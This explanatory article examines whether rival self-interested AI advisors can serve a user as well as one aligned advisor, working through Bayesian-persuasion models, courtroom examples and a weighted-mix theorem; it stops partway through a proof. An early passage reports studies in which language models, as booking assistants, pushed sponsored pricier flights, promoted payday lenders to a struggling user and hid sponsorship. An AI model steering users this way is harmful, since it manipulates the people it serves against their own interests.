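# Can competition among misaligned AI advisors serve a user as well as one aligned advisor?

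## One user, several self-interested advisors, and the standard of comparison

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims of the people it serves. Most researchers in the field try to bring a single system's aims closer to the user's. A smaller group assume that no available system shares the user's aims, and study whether several together can still serve her well, since each may have an incentive to tell her what the others would withhold.

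Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) formalized this question in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, which was first posted in September 2025 and appeared at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They conclude that competition can give the user about as much as one perfectly aligned advisor would, provided that her interests are close to a weighted mix of the advisors' interests. The significance of this result depends on the rules of the game they model and on the standard of comparison.

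A flight-booking assistant provides a simple example of the underlying problem. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as booking assistants, and most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) and two older OpenAI models. The system prompt, which is the text an operator places ahead of the conversation, told the model it was a travel assistant on a site with three sponsoring airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer only two flights, on similar schedules. The sponsored one was $1,200 to $1,500 and the other was $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%, and the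 two OpenAI models recommended it in 53%.

The user can protect herself to some extent. When she first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and 0%. But in another test, the user described money troubles and the operator's prompt told the model to promote payday lenders. The open models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues doubt that better-informed users or price-comparison sites would help much in that case. Commercial assistants need not behave this way. OpenAI, which now sells advertising in ChatGPT, says that its ads are clearly labeled and will not influence the answers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026).

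Now suppose the traveller can consult three assistants, each backed by a different airline. Each airline wants to sell its own seats and loses nothing if its assistant points out that a rival's fare is poor. Would she learn enough from the three assistants to book the flight she would have booked with the help of an honest friend at the airline desk?

### The order of play

The game has one user and any number of advisors. The user must choose an action, *a*, and how well it turns out depends on a state, *y*, that she cannot see. Her utility function is u(a, y), and each advisor *i* has its own, Uᵢ(a, y). In this basic version, an advisor's utility depends only on the user's action and the state, so being believed, liked or preferred to its rivals benefits an advisor only if it changes the user's action.

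Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI models, each made or sponsored by a drug company. The doctor has evidence from seeing the patient, and the models have information that the doctor lacks. Other things being equal, every model favours better treatment, but it also favours its sponsor's drugs. The doctor and the models start from the same prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities to all the ways a case might turn out.

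Play then goes as follows.

1. The advisors simultaneously fix their conversation rules. A conversation rule is a plan for what to reply, given what the advisor knows and what has passed between it and the user so far. It may involve chance.
2. The user sees all the rules. She settles how she will question the advisors and how she will act on what she hears.
3. Chance draws a case: the state, the user's evidence and the advisors' evidence.
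4. The user talks to each advisor privately, for a limited number of rounds.
5. She acts, and her action and the state together determine everyone's payoff.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game with several leaders. The advisors lead by choosing first, and the user follows, so she can adapt to their choices. She might ask them all the same question, or show the most promising answer to the other advisors and ask for criticism. The request for a comparison table in the flight test is an example.

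The game also assumes that the user reasons perfectly. She starts with the prior and, after each message, updates her belief by Bayes' rule, based on how likely the advisor's rule was to produce that message in each possible state. A message that is twice as likely when a defendant is guilty as when he is innocent doubles the odds of guilt. If an assistant recommends its sponsor regardless of the fares, its recommendation is equally likely in every state, so her belief doesn't change. After the conversation, she takes the action with the highest expected utility.

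Real users often don't know about an advisor's sponsor before the conversation starts, as the theory assumes they do. In one test by Maier and colleagues, the traveller had already named the cheaper airline she wanted. When the open models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly in about 72% of cases.

### Commitment and equilibrium

The model, including the idea that an advisor fixes its rule in advance, is based on the economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). That paper studied one advisor who sends one message. Collina and colleagues added rival advisors, back-and-forth conversations, and a user with evidence of her own.

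Commitment means that an advisor cannot revise its rule after seeing the facts. Without it, an advisor that promised candour would be tempted to break the promise whenever the facts were awkward, and a user who foresaw this would discount everything she heard. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong, but list settings that come close to it. American prosecutors must by law disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers who want a major journal to consider a clinical trial must register it before they enrol anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that an advisor with commitment gains at least as much from persuasion as it could under any other form of communication, so the model gives an upper limit on what a lone persuader can gain.

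For AI advisors, Collina and colleagues point to the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Training is expensive, the weights stay fixed once a company deploys the model, and the model carries little over from one session to the next. A user can learn the rule indirectly, by knowing which product she is using and how it has answered her and others before.

This describes an AI model reasonably well, but a product less well. The sponsorship instructions in the flight test were in the system prompt, which an operator can quickly rewrite without changing the weights. A product's underlying model can also change while its name stays the same. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, whereas the earlier results of Wu and colleagues implied about 71%. Their best guess is that the name covers several versions of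 the model, with safety training in between. A user who had learned the old rule would have been wrong about the new one, though the change benefited her. Collina and colleagues expect models of communication without commitment to matter more as AI agents begin to remember and adapt.

Once the advisors know how the user will respond to any set of rules, they are in effect playing a game among themselves. A Nash equilibrium of that game is a set of conversation rules in which no advisor *i* can raise the expected value of Uᵢ by changing its own rules while the others keep theirs. This condition covers only changes made by one advisor alone, so two advisors might still both gain by changing their rules together.

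A game can have many equilibria, and some may be much worse for the user than others. Collina and colleagues prove a minimum for the user's utility that holds in every equilibrium, which is harder than proving that a good equilibrium exists. They do not show how advisors would reach an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler settings.

### Two yardsticks

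What would it mean for the user to do well? The most demanding standard is the first-best, which Collina and colleagues write as OPT. It is the user's expected utility if she could see everything that she and the advisors know between them:

OPT = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, y) | the user's evidence and the advisors' evidence ) ]

The inner expectation averages over what remains uncertain given all the evidence. The user picks the best action for each body of evidence, and the outer expectation averages over the possible bodies of evidence. She can't do better than this through any conversation, because she can't learn more from a conversation than from the evidence.

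The second standard is the aligned-advisor benchmark, which is the most she could get from a single advisor whose utility function is identical to hers. Such an advisor would choose whichever conversation rule served her best. If it can tell her everything it knows, she reaches the first-best and the two standards coincide, but they differ when messages are too short or too few for that.

Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely conditions, each with its own treatment, and the doctor gets 1 for the right treatment and 0 for a wrong one. The advisor knows the condition, so the first-best is 1. But if the advisor can send only a single yes or no, even a perfectly aligned one can at best narrow the four conditions to two. The doctor then chooses the right treatment half the time, so the benchmark is 1/2. A second yes or no would raise the benchmark to 1. If an examination had already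 narrowed the conditions to two, the benchmark would also be 1 if the doctor could first tell the advisor which two.

The aligned advisor is the fairer comparison for a question about motives, because a narrow channel limits what the user can learn from any advisor, aligned or not. However, this compares several advisors with one. Each rival has its own channel, so when messages are short, the rivals together could in principle tell the user more than a single aligned advisor could.

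### A judge and two lawyers

A courtroom game that Collina and colleagues describe is small enough to solve by hand. The user is a judge, and the state is whether the defendant is guilty, which has probability 2/3. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer both know the truth. Each can send the judge one message, and she cannot ask questions. The payoffs are these:

| Verdict and truth | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence |
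|---|---|---|---|
| Convicts a guilty defendant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convicts an innocent defendant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquits a guilty defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquits an innocent defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge wants the correct verdict. The prosecutor prefers conviction and the defence prefers acquittal, whatever the truth, but each values winning more when the verdict is correct. In every row the judge's payoff is the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs, so her interests are exactly a mix of theirs.

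Let *p* be the probability of guilt the judge assigns when she decides. Her expected payoff is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p if she convicts and p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p if she acquits. She therefore convicts when *p* is above one half and acquits when it is below. At exactly one half she is indifferent and, by assumption, acquits.

With no advice, *p* is 2/3, and she convicts everyone, for an average payoff of (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 1) = 5/3. With full information, she always gets the verdict right and receives 2. An aligned advisor could get her the same payoff with a one-word truthful report, so the first-best and the aligned-advisor benchmark are both 2 here, and good advice raises her average payoff by 1/3.

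If the prosecutor is her only advisor, he says nothing useful. She already convicts everyone, and he cannot improve on that.

The defence has more to do. Silence means a conviction every time and a payoff of 0. Suppose instead that the defence lawyer commits to a rule: report "innocent" for every innocent defendant and also for some fraction of the guilty ones, and report "guilty" for the rest. The judge knows the fraction. This is how she and the defence fare as it grows:

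| Share of the guilty reported as "innocent" | Probability of guilt after "innocent" | How often she acquits | Defence's payoff | Judge's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| A quarter | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Half | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| Three quarters | 3/5 | Never | 0 | 5/3 |

Half is the best the defence can do. Innocent defendants make up 1/3 of all cases, and half of the guilty make up another 1/3, so a report of "innocent" leaves the judge at exactly even odds, and she acquits. Any more guilty defendants in the bundle would tip her towards conviction, and the defence would lose everything. No cleverer rule gets round this, because the judge acquits only when guilt is no likelier than innocence. Across all acquittals the guilty can never outnumber the innocent, and the half-and-half rule already acquits all of the innocent and as many of the guilty as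 that limit allows. (If the judge convicted when indifferent, the defence would report slightly fewer than half of the guilty as innocent, and almost nothing else would change.)

The judge's payoff is 5/3, the same as with no advice. A report of "guilty" makes her certain of guilt, and a report of "innocent" makes her less sure of it than before, but neither raises her payoff. After "guilty" she convicts, as she would have done anyway. After "innocent" she acquits, but the odds of guilt are then even, so convicting would have served her equally well. Meanwhile, the defence's payoff rises from 0 to 1, and two thirds of defendants go free, where none did before.

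This does not require lying. Suppose the defence commissions a forensic test that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, tells the judge the error rate, and hands over each result unaltered. The judge is not gullible either. She would do better if she could commit in advance to acquitting only when certain of innocence, because the defence would then have to disclose everything to win any acquittals. But she decides after the defence has chosen its test, and once she has an ambiguous result, she gains nothing by carrying out the threat.

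In Kamenica and Gentzkow's original courtroom example, the prosecutor persuades the judge. Each defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, so without more information the judge acquits. The prosecutor gains equally from any conviction. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. These two groups each make up 30% of all cases, so after an incriminating result the judge believes the probability of guilt is exactly one half, and in this version she convicts when indifferent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. She is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

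The judge's beliefs still average out correctly. She puts the probability of guilt at one half 60% of the time and at zero 40% of the time, which averages to 0.3, her starting belief. Bayes' rule imposes this constraint on every advisor, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it imposes no other. So an advisor cannot make a rational judge think guilt more likely on average, but it can group the cases so that her belief falls just on the advisor's preferred side of her threshold as often as possible.

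A single advisor can sometimes help a user even when its aims differ from hers. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) studied a user who must guess a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and who scores a point for each correct guess. Her AI advisor knows the string and wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. If the bits are statistically independent, the advisor can choose what to reveal about each one separately, and its best strategy leaves her with the same score she would get without advice. If the bits are correlated, a message about one also reveals something about the others, so she may score higher. Yachbes and Tardos prove that her gain is at most half of her no-advice score, and they construct a six-bit case in which it is about 26%.

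## What earlier persuasion theory says about rival advisors

In the bit-guessing game of Yachbes and Tardos, an aligned advisor would tell the user the whole string of *n* bits, and she would score *n*. If her only advisor is misaligned and wants her to guess 1s, its best strategy raises her score by at most half the difference between *n* and what she would score without advice.

The proof starts from a trade-off. For any single bit, count one point if the user guesses correctly and another if she guesses 1. The total is at most 1 when the bit is 0 and at most 2 when the bit is 1. Adding up over the string and averaging over the prior gives

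R + S ≤ n + P

where R is the user's expected score, S is the expected number of 1s she guesses (the advisor's payoff), and P is the expected number of 1s in the string. The more the advisor can secure for itself, the lower the limit on her score.

The advisor can always do fairly well by drawing a second string at random from the same prior and showing the user both strings without saying which is real. She thinks each is equally likely to be the real one, so wherever at least one has a 1, the true bit is 1 with probability at least one half, and she guesses 1 (the model breaks ties in the advisor's favour). If a bit is 1 with prior probability *p*, she guesses 1 with probability 2*p* − *p*².

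No rule can make the user guess 1 on that bit with probability above 2p, because at least half of those guesses must be right. The advisor's ceiling on each bit is therefore the smaller of 2p and 1. Let M be the sum of these ceilings. The two-string trick gets the advisor at least (P + M)/2. The user's score without advice, R₀, equals n + P − M, and substituting gives R ≤ (n + R₀)/2. Without advice, she can score at least n/2 by guessing the likelier value of each bit, so R₀ ≥ n/2 and R is at most 3/2 of R₀.

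If the bits are independent, the advisor can reach every ceiling at once. It says nothing about bits that are probably 1. It treats each of the others as the defence lawyer treated defendants, mixing just enough 0s in with the 1s to leave the user at even odds. Then S = M, and her score stays at R₀. Correlation between the bits can prevent this. In Yachbes and Tardos' six-bit example, the ceilings add up to 5.8, but no rule gets the advisor more than 5. The user gains the other 0.8, so her score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31. An aligned advisor would have got her 6. Even 3.9 is a best case, because when several rules suit the advisor equally well, Yachbes and Tardos count the one that is best for the user. They don't determine the largest possible ratio, which lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

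### Competition compared with collusion

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) concludes that, in general, competition among persuaders can either increase or decrease the information they produce. But a long tradition in law and politics holds that competition produces more. In a talk of the same name, Gentzkow and Kamenica gave media-ownership rules, First Amendment law and the adversarial trial as examples of this tradition.

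The paper compares competition with collusion, in which the advisors jointly choose whatever maximizes the sum of their payoffs. It ranks one outcome as more informative than another if you could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first. Any user, whatever she wants, does at least as well with the more informative outcome.

Gentzkow and Kamenica found the exact condition under which competition is never less informative than collusion, whatever the advisors' preferences. Each advisor must be able, acting alone, to move the user from the present outcome to any feasible, more informative one. Suppose this condition holds and the advisors are in an equilibrium less informative than the collusive outcome. Any one of them could produce the collusive outcome alone, but because they are in equilibrium, none would gain by doing so. Then (ties aside) the collusive outcome can't maximize their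 total payoff, which contradicts the definition of collusion. The same condition determines whether adding advisors, or making their interests less alike, must increase the information the user gets.

The condition holds in the setting of Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. There, each advisor can choose any test of the state, including one whose results are correlated with a rival's. An advisor can add to what the others reveal but can never take anything away. So if any advisor would prefer a more informative outcome, the present one is not an equilibrium. (This covers only pure strategies, in which advisors don't randomize over which rule to adopt.)

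We can therefore test whether an outcome is an equilibrium by checking each belief the user might end up with, treating each advisor in turn as a lone persuader who starts from that belief. If any advisor could gain by disclosing more, that belief cannot arise in equilibrium. If no advisor could gain at any of the beliefs the user might reach, the outcome is an equilibrium.

In the courtroom game, how much the judge learns depends on the rival lawyers' payoffs. If each lawyer instead gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, whatever the truth, the judge always learns whether the defendant is guilty. When her probability of guilt is above one half but short of certainty, she convicts, and the defence would gain by disclosing more and winning some acquittals. When it is one half or less but above zero, she acquits, and the prosecutor would gain by disclosing more. Neither lawyer can gain by disclosing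 more once she is certain.

If a second defence lawyer replaces the prosecutor, neither lawyer objects to a probability of one half, because the judge acquits at that probability. The rule that reports every innocent defendant and half of the guilty as "innocent" then passes the test, and the judge still gets only 5/3. Full disclosure also passes, because if both lawyers hand over the same complete report, neither can withdraw the information alone. But the theory gives no reason to expect the lawyers to choose full disclosure over the other equilibrium.

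The two lawyers would also choose the half-and-half rule if they colluded. The theorem holds here but guarantees the judge nothing, and her aligned-advisor benchmark is still 2. Comparing competition with collusion cannot show how close she comes to that benchmark, because the collusive outcome depends on what the advisors want and may be worthless to her. The ranking by informativeness is also incomplete. If a doctor learns from one outcome whether a drug works and from another whether it is safe, neither outcome is more informative, but one may be much more useful to her.

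The result that adding advisors never reduces information is also fragile. According to *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), Li and Norman showed in 2018 that it fails without any one of its assumptions, such as pure strategies or the freedom to correlate tests.

### Advisors with opposite interests

The freedom to correlate is a lot to assume. A laboratory that has read its rival's report can concentrate on the cases the report left open, whereas a laboratory working separately can't. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, studied advisors who work separately. Each picks a test with a finite number of possible results, and once the state is fixed, one test's result has no bearing on another's. They also assume that the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one advisor gains, the others lose. (Payoffs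 that add up to any other constant work equally well.)

A courtroom in which the lawyers care only about winning fits these assumptions. Either side can disclose everything, which guarantees the defence an acquittal in the 1/3 of cases where the defendant is innocent and the prosecutor a conviction in the other 2/3. These shares add up to 1, so neither side can win more than its share in equilibrium.

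If the prosecutor's test leaves some cases unresolved, the defence can respond with a test that clears every innocent defendant and a tiny fraction of the guilty. If that fraction is small enough, being cleared outweighs any inconclusive result from the prosecutor's test, and the judge acquits. The defence then wins the cases of all the innocent defendants and a few of the guilty, which is more than its share. So in equilibrium the prosecutor's test can't leave any case unresolved. By the same reasoning with the roles reversed, neither can the defence's.

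With more than two states, Ravindran and Cui prove that the user learns the true state in every equilibrium exactly when the advisors' utilities are "globally nonlinear". To check this condition for a pair of states, suppose the user knows that one of the two is true, and plot each advisor's expected payoff against the probability she gives to one of them. Utilities are globally nonlinear if, for every pair, at least one advisor's graph is not a straight line. If all the graphs for some pair are straight lines, no advisor gains or loses on average by telling her which of the two states is true, so they may leave her uncertain.

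In their example, an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist advise a politician on whether the threat from climate change is low, medium or high. If she would pass the same strong law for a medium or a high threat, neither lobbyist gains by telling her which of the two it is. She may never find out, but she still passes the right law.

Collina and colleagues treat this condition as a serious restriction because it can't hold when there are more states than actions. They are right if the user needs to learn the state. But Ravindran and Cui also show that, even with more states than actions, she learns enough to take her first-best action in every equilibrium, as long as nobody is indifferent between two actions in any state. The zero-sum assumption is therefore the more restrictive one for the user's payoff.

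Every equilibrium is still close to full disclosure when the game is only close to zero-sum, provided the advisors' utilities are globally nonlinear. Two directly opposed advisors with globally nonlinear utilities are also enough for full disclosure, whatever the other advisors want. Ravindran and Cui conclude that a user who already has some experts and can add one more should choose the one who disagrees most with the rest.

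When the advisors' interests are further from zero-sum, more competition may not give the user more information. Ravindran and Cui report examples in which adding an advisor creates an equilibrium less informative than any that existed without it. In other examples, greater disagreement between two advisors creates less informative equilibria.

Even opposed advisors can fail the user if they have too few tests to choose from. Ravindran and Cui give an example with two equally likely states and two advisors. Advisor 1 wins a point from Advisor 2 if the user's probability for the first state ends up at exactly 0.25 or 0.75, and Advisor 2 wins a point if it ends up at 0.26 or 0.74. Each advisor can say nothing, run a very weak test that moves the user's probability to about 0.49 or 0.51, or run a strong test that moves it to one of that advisor's own winning values.

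Each advisor would run its strong test if it were alone. When both are present, a strong test is risky because the rival's weak test can move the user's belief from 0.75 to 0.74, or from 0.74 to 0.75, and win the rival the point. In the only equilibrium, both run the weak test. A user guessing the state would be right 75% of the time with Advisor 1 alone, 74% with Advisor 2 alone, and about 51% with both.

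Those payoffs are contrived, since real advisors rarely care about tiny changes in someone's belief. Ravindran and Cui show that when payoffs depend instead on the user's choice among a finite set of actions, she almost always still gets her first-best outcome, even if each advisor can only choose how many times to repeat one imperfect test, with full disclosure as the limiting option.

### When both experts lean the same way

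Gradwohl and colleagues use an example with two policy experts to show that rivalry can also fail in a more ordinary way. A policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and the user wants to adopt it only if it is beneficial. She gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. Both experts know whether the policy is beneficial. Each expert is usually biased and wants the policy adopted either way, but with a small probability ε, independent of the other, an expert is unbiased and wants what the user wants. Each expert knows whether it is biased but not whether its rival is.

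With only one expert, the user hears the truth if the expert is unbiased and "adopt" if it is biased. She follows the advice, and her payoff is 1/2 + ε/2.

Suppose the user consults two such experts and adopts the policy only if both recommend it. She now avoids a harmful policy whenever at least one expert is unbiased, so her payoff is 1/2 + (1 − (1 − ε)²)/2. This is an equilibrium because an unbiased expert always gets the outcome it wants, and a biased one fails to only when the policy is harmful and its rival is unbiased. In that case, nothing the biased expert says could persuade the user, because she knows that only an unbiased expert would have warned her.

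The user does much better if she inspects the experts' rules and then listens to only one expert, whichever offers her more. Every equilibrium then gives her full information.

| How the user takes advice | Her payoff | If ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One expert available | 1/2 + ε/2 | 0.55 |
| Two experts, and she hears both (one equilibrium) | 1/2 + (1 − (1 − ε)²)/2 | 0.595 |
| Two experts, and she picks one (every equilibrium) | 1 | 1 |

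Letting the user pick which expert to listen to works because each expert wants to be picked, since its rival's interests may turn out to differ from its own. An expert can win her over by disclosing slightly more than its rival does. It loses nothing by doing so, because it can limit the extra disclosure to occasions when its interests match hers. The rival can then do the same, and this competition can stop only when the user gets everything she needs.

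Gradwohl and colleagues prove this for any number of experts and nearly any preferences, including equilibria in which the experts randomize over rules. They assume that each expert knows the facts that matter to the user and everyone has a single best action in each situation. Their main assumption is that, whatever the user's situation and whatever one expert wants, each of the other experts has some chance of wanting the action that is best for the user. If ε is zero, that chance disappears, so both experts can safely make the offer a lone biased expert would make, and the user's payoff falls to 1/2.

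The jump from 1/2 to 1 as soon as ε is positive is a reason for caution in applying the theorem. If both experts use the lone expert's rule, each is picked half the time, and an expert that made sure it was picked would raise its expected payoff by ε(1 − ε)/2. That gain is 0.045 when ε is 0.1 and about 0.005 when ε is 0.01. The theorem relies on experts pursuing gains this small, which a company might not do.

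Experts may also prefer to avoid this kind of competition by not committing to a rule. In another example from Gradwohl and colleagues, two lobbyists advise a regulator on electronic cigarettes. If they commit to rules and the regulator picks one of them, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If they can't commit, there is an equilibrium in which they say nothing useful and each gets 0.5.

### Partly shared interests

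Many rivals are neither wholly opposed nor biased in the same direction, including the drug companies' models in the doctor example and the lawyers in the original courtroom game. The lawyers' payoffs add up to 2 after a correct verdict and 1 after a wrong one, so the game isn't zero-sum and Ravindran and Cui's theorem doesn't apply. Gradwohl and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply either, because there is no chance that the prosecutor wants an acquittal.

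Gentzkow and Kamenica's test predicts full disclosure in that courtroom, provided that the lawyers can correlate their evidence. But someone has to repeat the test for each new set of payoffs. Their general condition concerns which experiments the advisors can run and doesn't restrict how the advisors' interests relate to the user's. A theorem has to restrict that relationship to compare the user's equilibrium payoff with what she would get from one aligned advisor. Ideally, it would also limit her loss when the restriction holds only approximately. Collina and colleagues' condition on preferences is an attempt to do this.

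The theorems also assume that a rival can supply what an advisor leaves out, which is impossible if each seller knows only the quality of its own product. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, find that such sellers disclose more as their number grows, but disclose fully only in the limit of infinitely many. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, show that with two such sellers, whether honest reporting is an equilibrium depends on the buyer's prior. If the buyer, unlike the judge who faced the defence alone, can commit in advance to how she will respond to what she learns, she can make honesty an equilibrium under any prior and get her highest possible payoff.

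### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

All these guarantees apply to advisors that have already reached an equilibrium. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies how hard such an equilibrium is to compute.

An advisor's best response is the rule that serves it best when its rivals' rules are fixed. An advisor with no rivals can find its best rule efficiently by linear programming, a standard optimization method. With even one rival, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is hard because each message from the rival leaves the user with a different belief, and the advisor must design one rule that works on all of these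 beliefs at once, as if it were addressing a crowd of users who disagree. Finding a rule that is very close to the best is also NP-hard.

Hossain and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium among the advisors is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. Such a game always has an equilibrium, but every known general method can take an impractically long time to find one. The result holds even with two advisors, two states and four actions, if there are many possible messages. The proof covers only games in which the user has tied best actions in some state, and only certain ways of breaking the ties.

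If the user has a single best action in every state, there is a simple equilibrium in which the advisors together reveal that action. No single advisor can change her mind, because the others have already told her what to do. The messages can be very short. With 16 possible actions and five advisors, one yes or no from each is enough, because the advisors can arrange their answers so that any four answers identify the right action.

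Advisors may not settle on full disclosure. Hossain and colleagues used neural networks to search for *local* equilibria, in which no advisor can gain by changing its rule slightly, though a larger change might help. They tested 1,250 randomly generated games with two or four advisors. The local equilibria they found typically gave the advisors more than full disclosure would. They didn't report the user's payoffs, but she can't have done better than under full disclosure, which is the best she can get.

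These hardness results concern the worst cases. Some games are easy to solve, and the courtroom game takes only a few lines of arithmetic. But a company that improves its advisor through small adjustments, keeping those that serve its own goals better, could stop at a local equilibrium. A theorem about Nash equilibria would then not predict how well the user will do.

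## The main theorem: the user's interests as a weighted mix of the advisors' interests

Under the condition that Collina and colleagues propose, no single advisor has to want what the user wants. It is enough that some weighted mix of the advisors' utilities comes close to hers. With *k* advisors, there must be weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative, and a constant *c* such that, for every action *a* and every state *y*,

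−ε ≤ u(a, y) − (w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c) ≤ ε

This is the hull condition, which Collina and colleagues call market alignment. Each advisor's weight sets how much its utility counts in the mix. The offset *c* allows the mix to differ from the user's utility by a constant, which doesn't affect anyone's choices. The alignment error ε is the largest remaining gap across all actions and states. Utilities in the paper run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.05 is a twentieth of the full scale.

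The paper's weights add up to 1 only for convenience, since doubling an advisor's utility function leaves its choices unchanged and halves the weight it needs. In the courtroom game, for example, the two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so weights of 1 and 1 with no offset fit exactly. But the ban on negative weights matters, because without it an advisor who wanted the exact opposite of what the user wants would fit perfectly with a weight of −1, even though it would tell her nothing.

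Yachbes and Tardos describe the condition geometrically. Each utility function is a point, with one coordinate for every pair of action and state. The weighted averages of two advisors' points fill the line segment between them, and those of three advisors' points fill a triangle. In general, the weighted averages of all the advisors' points fill a region called the convex hull. The user's point can be far from every advisor's point and still lie inside this region.

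### Biases that cancel

Collina and colleagues' example of the doctor and the drug companies' models shows how the condition could arise. Let q(a, y) be the quality of treatment *a* for a patient in state *y*. The doctor cares only about quality, so u = q. Each of *k* companies has one drug, and its model's utility is q plus a bonus *b* whenever the doctor prescribes that drug.

Suppose every available treatment is one of these drugs. Every prescription then earns exactly one model the bonus, so the average of the *k* utilities is always q + b/k. An offset of −b/k removes the excess, so ε is 0 however large the bonus is. If the bonuses differ, the weights must differ too. For two companies with bonuses of 0.1 and 0.3, weights of 3/4 and 1/4 add 0.075 to the value of either drug, and an offset of −0.075 again makes ε 0.

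Gentzkow and Kamenica had already studied a pair of advisors like this, with utilities *f* + *bg* and *f* − *bg*. They proved that increasing *b* can only remove equilibria, and that full disclosure is always an equilibrium. The average of the two utilities is *f*, so if *f* is the user's utility, the hull condition holds exactly for every *b*.

The cancellation is no longer perfect if the doctor can also prescribe nothing. The average utility is b/k too high for every drug but correct for prescribing nothing, so adding a single constant can't fix both. The best constant, −b/(2k), leaves the average b/(2k) too high for every drug and b/(2k) too low for prescribing nothing. A generic drug that none of the companies makes would have the same effect. The error shrinks as more companies join, because each company's bonus then makes up a smaller part of the average.

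Adding models doesn't reduce a bias that they all share. Suppose each model gets the bonus *b* when the doctor prescribes any drug. Then all *k* utilities are the same function, and every weighted average of them equals that function. The best offset is −*b*/2, which leaves an error of *b*/2 for any *k*.

| Which prescriptions earn a model its bonus | Can the doctor prescribe nothing? | ε | If b = 0.2 and k = 2 | If b = 0.2 and k = 10 |
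|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its sponsor's drug | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its sponsor's drug | Yes | b/(2k) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Any drug | Yes | b/2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ravindran and Cui's theorem requires the advisors' whole utilities to be zero-sum. Collina and colleagues point out that their own condition requires this only for the misaligned parts, and only approximately and after reweighting. The rest of each utility must give some weight to the user's interests. If the companies cared only about sales, no mix of their utilities would depend on the patient's condition, and the hull condition would fail badly. If quality had a weight of only 0.1 in each model's utility, the weights in the mix would have to be ten times larger to compensate, which would also make the error in the second row of the table ten times larger.

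The condition might also hold because developers try to build aligned systems and make random errors. Collina and colleagues model this by assuming that each advisor's utility is an independent random draw that equals the user's on average, for every action and state. They calculate how many advisors are enough for a simple average of the advisors' utilities to come close to the user's. With 10 actions and 10 states, 415 advisors give at least a 95% chance that the error is at most 0.1. With 1,000 of each, 876 advisors are enough. Fewer may be enough, because the calculation covers the worst case and uses only equal weights. But independence is a strong assumption. Developers who train on similar data or copy each other's methods may make the same mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove a shared mistake, just as it didn't remove the shared bias towards prescribing.

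### The theorem and its proof

The aligned rule is the rule a perfectly aligned advisor would choose, and the aligned-advisor benchmark, B, is the user's expected utility under that rule. Collina and colleagues prove that if the hull condition holds with error ε, the user's expected utility is at least B − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium.

The theorem also requires what Collina and colleagues call the identical induced distribution condition. If one advisor switches to the aligned rule, starting from any set of conversation rules, the user must take the same actions in the same states with the same probabilities, whichever advisor switched. This holds whenever the aligned rule lets her learn her best action, because she will take that action whichever advisor she learns it from. Collina and colleagues assume that she breaks ties in a fixed way. If each advisor can hand over everything it knows,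 the condition is met and B equals the first-best.

It can fail when messages are short. For the patient with four equally likely conditions, suppose that each of two advisors can send one yes-or-no message. Advisor 1 sends nothing, and Advisor 2 reports whether the condition's number is odd or even. The aligned rule is to report whether the condition is among the first two or the last two. If Advisor 1 switches to the aligned rule, the doctor gets both reports and can identify the condition. If Advisor 2 switches instead, she gets only the aligned report and has to guess between two conditions.

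The proof starts from an arbitrary equilibrium. E₀ denotes an average over what happens in that equilibrium, and E₁ denotes an average over what happens after one advisor switches to the aligned rule.

1. After the switch, the user could ignore all the other advisors and get B. She does whatever serves her best, so E₁(u) ≥ B.
2. In an equilibrium, no advisor gains by switching. So E₁(Uᵢ) ≤ E₀(Uᵢ) for every advisor *i*.
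3. Multiply each of these inequalities by the advisor's weight and add them up. The weights aren't negative, so the direction of the inequality doesn't change, and E₁(w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ) ≤ E₀(w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ).
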